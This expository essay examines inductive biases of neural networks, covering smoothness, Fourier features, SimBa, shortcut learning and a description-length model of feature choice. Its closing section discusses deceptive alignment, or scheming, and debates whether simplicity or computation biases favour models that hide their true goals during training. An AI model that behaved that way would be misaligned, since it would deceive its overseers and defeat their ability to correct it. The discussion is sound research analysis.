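In tabular data, such as bank records, columns have different meanings, and some contain categories rather than quantities. On 16 such classification datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single columns, and boosting adds many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

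Learned activations closed the gap, and so did the much simpler change of using $\tanh(\alpha x)$ with $\alpha$ chosen on validation data. The best networks learned a separate curve for each column and applied it before the first layer, and some of them beat the trees. These networks' outputs had sharp steps at particular values of single columns, as the outputs of trees do.

More complexity did not always help. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, the most accurate networks had low total variation, and ReLU did quite well. On another credit dataset, accuracy peaked at a higher complexity.

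Teney and colleagues also examined the weights near trained solutions on an electricity dataset. In the most accurate network, random changes to the weights produced functions even more complex than the trained one. Complex functions take up more of that network's weight space, which suggests that the architecture, not just the training, shifted the bias.

Smoothness and formula length lead to different designs for such data. Suppose a shop closes on Wednesdays and Sundays. If the days are numbered from 1 to 7, the shop switches between open and closed three times from day 1 to day 7, so the rule is irregular for a learner that prefers smooth functions. But the formula for when the shop is open is short, just "not (day 3 or day 7)". A decision tree is a kind of DNF, because each path to a "yes" is an AND of conditions and the tree outputs "yes" if any such path applies. Someone who measured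 simplicity by formula length would therefore have chosen trees, or a network that can easily produce steps, while someone who measured it by smoothness would have stayed with ReLU.

Neural networks also caught up with trees through pretraining. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) introduced TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. It takes in a new table's labelled rows together with the rows to predict, and needs no further training. It beat tuned boosted trees on datasets with up to 10,000 rows. The artificial tables came from random causal models that included both small neural networks and decision trees, so the designers set the bias through the training data and covered both smooth and rule-like functions.

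Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *TabArena*, a benchmark they keep up to date. Boosted trees still performed well, and pretrained models such as TabPFN did best on small datasets. Other deep networks matched the trees when they had enough computing time and several were combined.

### Fine detail and Fourier features

A bias towards smoothness also makes it harder for a network to reproduce a detailed signal. For example, a network can store a photograph as a function from a pixel's coordinates to its colour. Sharp edges in the photograph then give the function high-frequency components, unlike in image classification. A ReLU network trained this way learns a blurred version of the photograph first.

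Researchers in computer graphics deal with this by adding Fourier features. Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, used the same idea for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They replaced the network's first layer with waves,

$$z_j(x) = \sin(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where the $w_j$ start as random numbers. Their spread, the bandwidth, sets the range of frequencies.

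The two-layer network on a circle from the section on smoothness shows why this works. There, a wave with $k = 15$ took about 6,650 steps to learn to within 5%. If the network receives the angle $5\theta$ instead of $\theta$, the same wave has frequency 3 in terms of the new input and takes about 265 steps to learn. But the network can no longer represent waves whose frequency is not a multiple of 5, so in practice practitioners supply many frequencies at once. The bandwidth also needs tuning. If it is too high, each training example affects only the predictions for inputs very close to it, and the network hardly generalises.

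Yang and his co-authors wanted the network to fit high frequencies because a value function can be rough even when the environment's rules are simple. The value function estimates the total future reward from each state and gives a reward $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$. If every step doubles the difference between two states, the reward ten steps ahead varies 1,024 times as fast with the starting state as the immediate reward does. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that later reward still has 90% of the immediate reward's weight.

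In a toy problem whose state is a single number, a four-layer ReLU network could not fit the value function in 400 passes through the data, even when the researchers trained it on the correct values. A 12-layer network also failed. The four-layer network succeeded after 2,000 passes, and one with Fourier features succeeded after 400. Program length would not have predicted this difficulty, because a short program can compute the value function by simulating the steps and adding up the rewards.

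In the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control tasks for simulated robots, agents with Fourier features did better than agents with ordinary networks on the complex tasks and equally well on the simpler ones. On a task where a four-legged robot has to run, they needed only a sixth as many training updates to match the ordinary network.

### SimBa

Two years later, another group argued for the opposite change on the same kind of task. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, thought that large networks overfit in reinforcement learning and need a stronger bias towards low frequencies. Their architecture, SimBa, rescales each input by its running mean and spread, and adds residual connections and layer normalisation. They scored architectures by

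$$s = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{c(f_\theta)}\right],$$

where $c$ is the average frequency on a grid of inputs, as in *Neural Redshift*, and the average runs over 100 random settings of the weights.

Switching to SimBa raised the average return on seven difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, where the maximum return is 1,000. The increase was 570 points for the learning algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC), 480 for DDPG and 170 for TD-MPC2. Increasing the number of weights from 0.1 million to 17 million improved SimBa but made an ordinary network worse.

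It is less clear that the frequency bias caused these gains. Across 12 architectures, the correlation between the score and the return was 0.54, so the score accounted for about 29% of the variation in return. Among architectures that normalised their inputs, the correlation was 0.79 and the score accounted for about 62%. Eight of the 12 were variants of SimBa, so they provide little independent evidence.

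Removing the input normalisation raised the score but significantly lowered the returns. Lee and colleagues suggest that the score does not reflect the benefit of normalisation because it is computed on a grid of evenly spread inputs. The grid also has only two input dimensions, while the humanoid tasks have 67 and the dog tasks 223. A designer who relied on the score alone would have left out the normalisation and got lower returns.

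In later independent work, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that SimBa gets worse beyond about 17 million weights. Randomly removing some of the connections before training prevented this. In networks with about 109 million weights, it raised returns by up to 40% on some tasks. It also raised the simplicity score by 0.3 to 0.4, not much less than the 0.5 difference between SimBa and an ordinary network.

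Pruning also left fewer units inactive during training, kept the weights smaller, and reduced interference between the gradients from different examples. Any of these changes could explain the improvement. It can't be due to the number of trainable weights, because large pruned networks beat smaller unpruned networks with the same number.

SimBa's designers have since put more emphasis on stable training. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents SimbaV2, which limits the size of the weights and internal signals and keeps the gradients steady. Its average normalised return on 57 tasks was 0.848, compared with 0.818 for the version of SimBa that uses the most compute. *V-Simba* (2026) applies similar constraints to agents that learn from images. *Mind the Phase* (2026) compares SimBa with ordinary networks on legged robots,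 but notes that the two differ in several components at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of normalisation.

The results with Fourier features make the frequency explanation harder to accept. On the four-legged running task, SimBa, which favours lower frequencies, raised SAC's return from 117 to 884. Fourier features, which favour higher frequencies, also helped on that task. Network size may explain why both helped, since a small network with few updates can underfit while a large one overfits. But both changes also stabilise training. Fourier features reduce how much an update for one state disturbs the estimates for other states, and SimBa's normalisation keeps the internal signals on a constant scale. A designer using only the frequency measure would not know whether to favour lower or higher frequencies.

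### Shortcuts

A classifier trained to tell water birds from land birds may learn to look for water in the background. This works as long as the birds appear in their usual habitats. It is an example of shortcut learning, where a network relies on a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but not elsewhere. When two features fit the training data, the network's bias determines which one it uses.

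Teney and colleagues trained networks on images that combine an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy was at chance when only the photograph was informative. With an activation function learned for the photographs, the network relied on them much more, though it was less accurate than a network trained on informative photographs alone. After enough training, it too relied mainly on the digits. The researchers also had to know which feature they wanted, because they learned the activation function on validation images where only the photograph was informative.

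The ReLU result does not help to choose between measures, because recognising digits is simpler than recognising objects in photographs by almost any general measure. The learned activation is more informative, because it changed which feature the network used while the training images and the two competing rules stayed the same, and no measure that depends only on the function can explain that change.

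Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict how the choice depends on the amount of data. Like Goldblum's group, they imagine sending the labels by first describing a model and then encoding the labels with its help. With $N$ examples, the expected length of the message is

$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the model's description in bits. The first term is paid once and the second for every example, so a costly but accurate model eventually overtakes a cheap one.

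For example, suppose the task is to decide whether a coloured digit is at least 5. The colour gives the right answer for 75% of the images and takes 50 bits to describe. The shape gives it for 95% and takes 1,000 bits. Each image also carries one of 100 watermarks, which shows whether red stands for large or small digits in that image. The watermark and the colour together always give the right answer, but memorising the watermarks takes 10,000 bits. Once the rule is known, encoding each label takes 0.811 bits with the colour rule, 0.286 bits with the shape rule, and no bits with the watermark rule.

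| Total length in bits | 500 examples | 5,000 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | **456** | 4,106 | 40,614 |
| Shape | 1,143 | **2,432** | 15,320 |
| Watermark and colour | 10,000 | 10,000 | **10,000** |

The network switches from the colour rule to the shape rule at about 1,810 examples, and from the shape rule to the watermark rule at about 31,400. If the colour were right only 60% of the time, the first switch would come at about 1,390. More data therefore help the network stop relying on colour, but a very large dataset leads it to a rule that fails if the watermarks change.

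Marty's group tested these predictions on images of this kind with small fully connected networks. To estimate $L(p)$ for a feature, they trained networks on data where only that feature was informative and added up the extra loss along the way:

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\ell_i - \ell_N),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on new data after training on $i$ examples. A feature that the network learns from a few examples thus has a short description. The researchers then trained networks on images with competing features and recorded when the main feature changed. Across the different settings, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976, and the values themselves were close. The networks changed over gradually, whereas the theory predicts sudden switches.

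The result supports a description length measured on the network itself, which differs from Kolmogorov complexity. The argument is not circular, because Marty and colleagues measured each feature separately and predicted what would happen when the features competed. But they needed many training runs for each estimate, and they tested only small networks on artificial images with clearly separate features. Features in real data overlap, and a network may use several at once.

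General measures would also rank colour as simpler than shape, but a designer could not use them to work out how much data to collect. The formula also shows that more data cannot help when two features predict the labels equally well. The second term is then the same for both, so the network learns whichever feature is simpler for it, however large the dataset is. The designer then has to change the data so that the features predict different labels, or change the network's bias.

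### Hidden objectives

A similar problem arises with the goals of trained AI systems. A model that behaves well throughout training might be pursuing the intended goal, or it might have another goal and behave well because it has worked out that this serves that goal for now. Researchers call the second case deceptive alignment or scheming. Both explanations fit the training data, so predictions about which is more likely depend on the assumed bias.

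Some arguments assume that training favors solutions with short descriptions. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that this preference makes a model more likely to have an internal goal. A difficult task calls for many different responses, and a search procedure with a goal can represent all of them compactly. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) discusses how the same preference could affect which goal the model has. Many different goals would lead a scheming model to behave well in training, so training could settle on one that is very simple to describe, while the intended goal may be complicated.

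The opposing argument is that a scheming model needs more computation, because it has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, and a model that has the intended goal can skip this step. In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, Paul Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain a hidden agent with its own aims. It seems that removing the agent's extra reasoning would give a smaller circuit, but he had no proof.

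Carlsmith counts the extra reasoning as a point against scheming, though he thinks it could take little computation. He also doubts that a simpler goal makes the model much simpler, because a model that already has the relevant concepts only needs to point to one of them. Pointing to one of a million concepts takes about 20 bits, which is tiny compared with billions of weights. But under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, 20 bits change the probability by a factor of about a million. The strength of the bias therefore matters as well as the measure of complexity, as it did for the tanh networks with different $\sigma_w$.

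Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the argument that scheming is likely because more goals lead to it than to honest behaviour. They argue that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that networks will overfit, since most functions that fit the training data fail on new data. A defender of the counting argument can reply that one should count settings of the weights, or programs weighted by their length, instead of functions, but the conclusion then depends on which measure is chosen.

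The experiments on bits and digits do not show which side is right about large models. An ordinary network gains nothing by finishing early, since it runs every layer for every input. Extra reasoning only takes up units and layers it could have used for the task. A model that writes out its steps can do more of this reasoning, unless training penalises long answers. If a bias towards short descriptions favours hidden goals and a bias towards less computation discourages them, developers have a reason to limit or penalise the computation a model does before it answers. Someone who expects networks to favour small circuits anyway would see less need for that.
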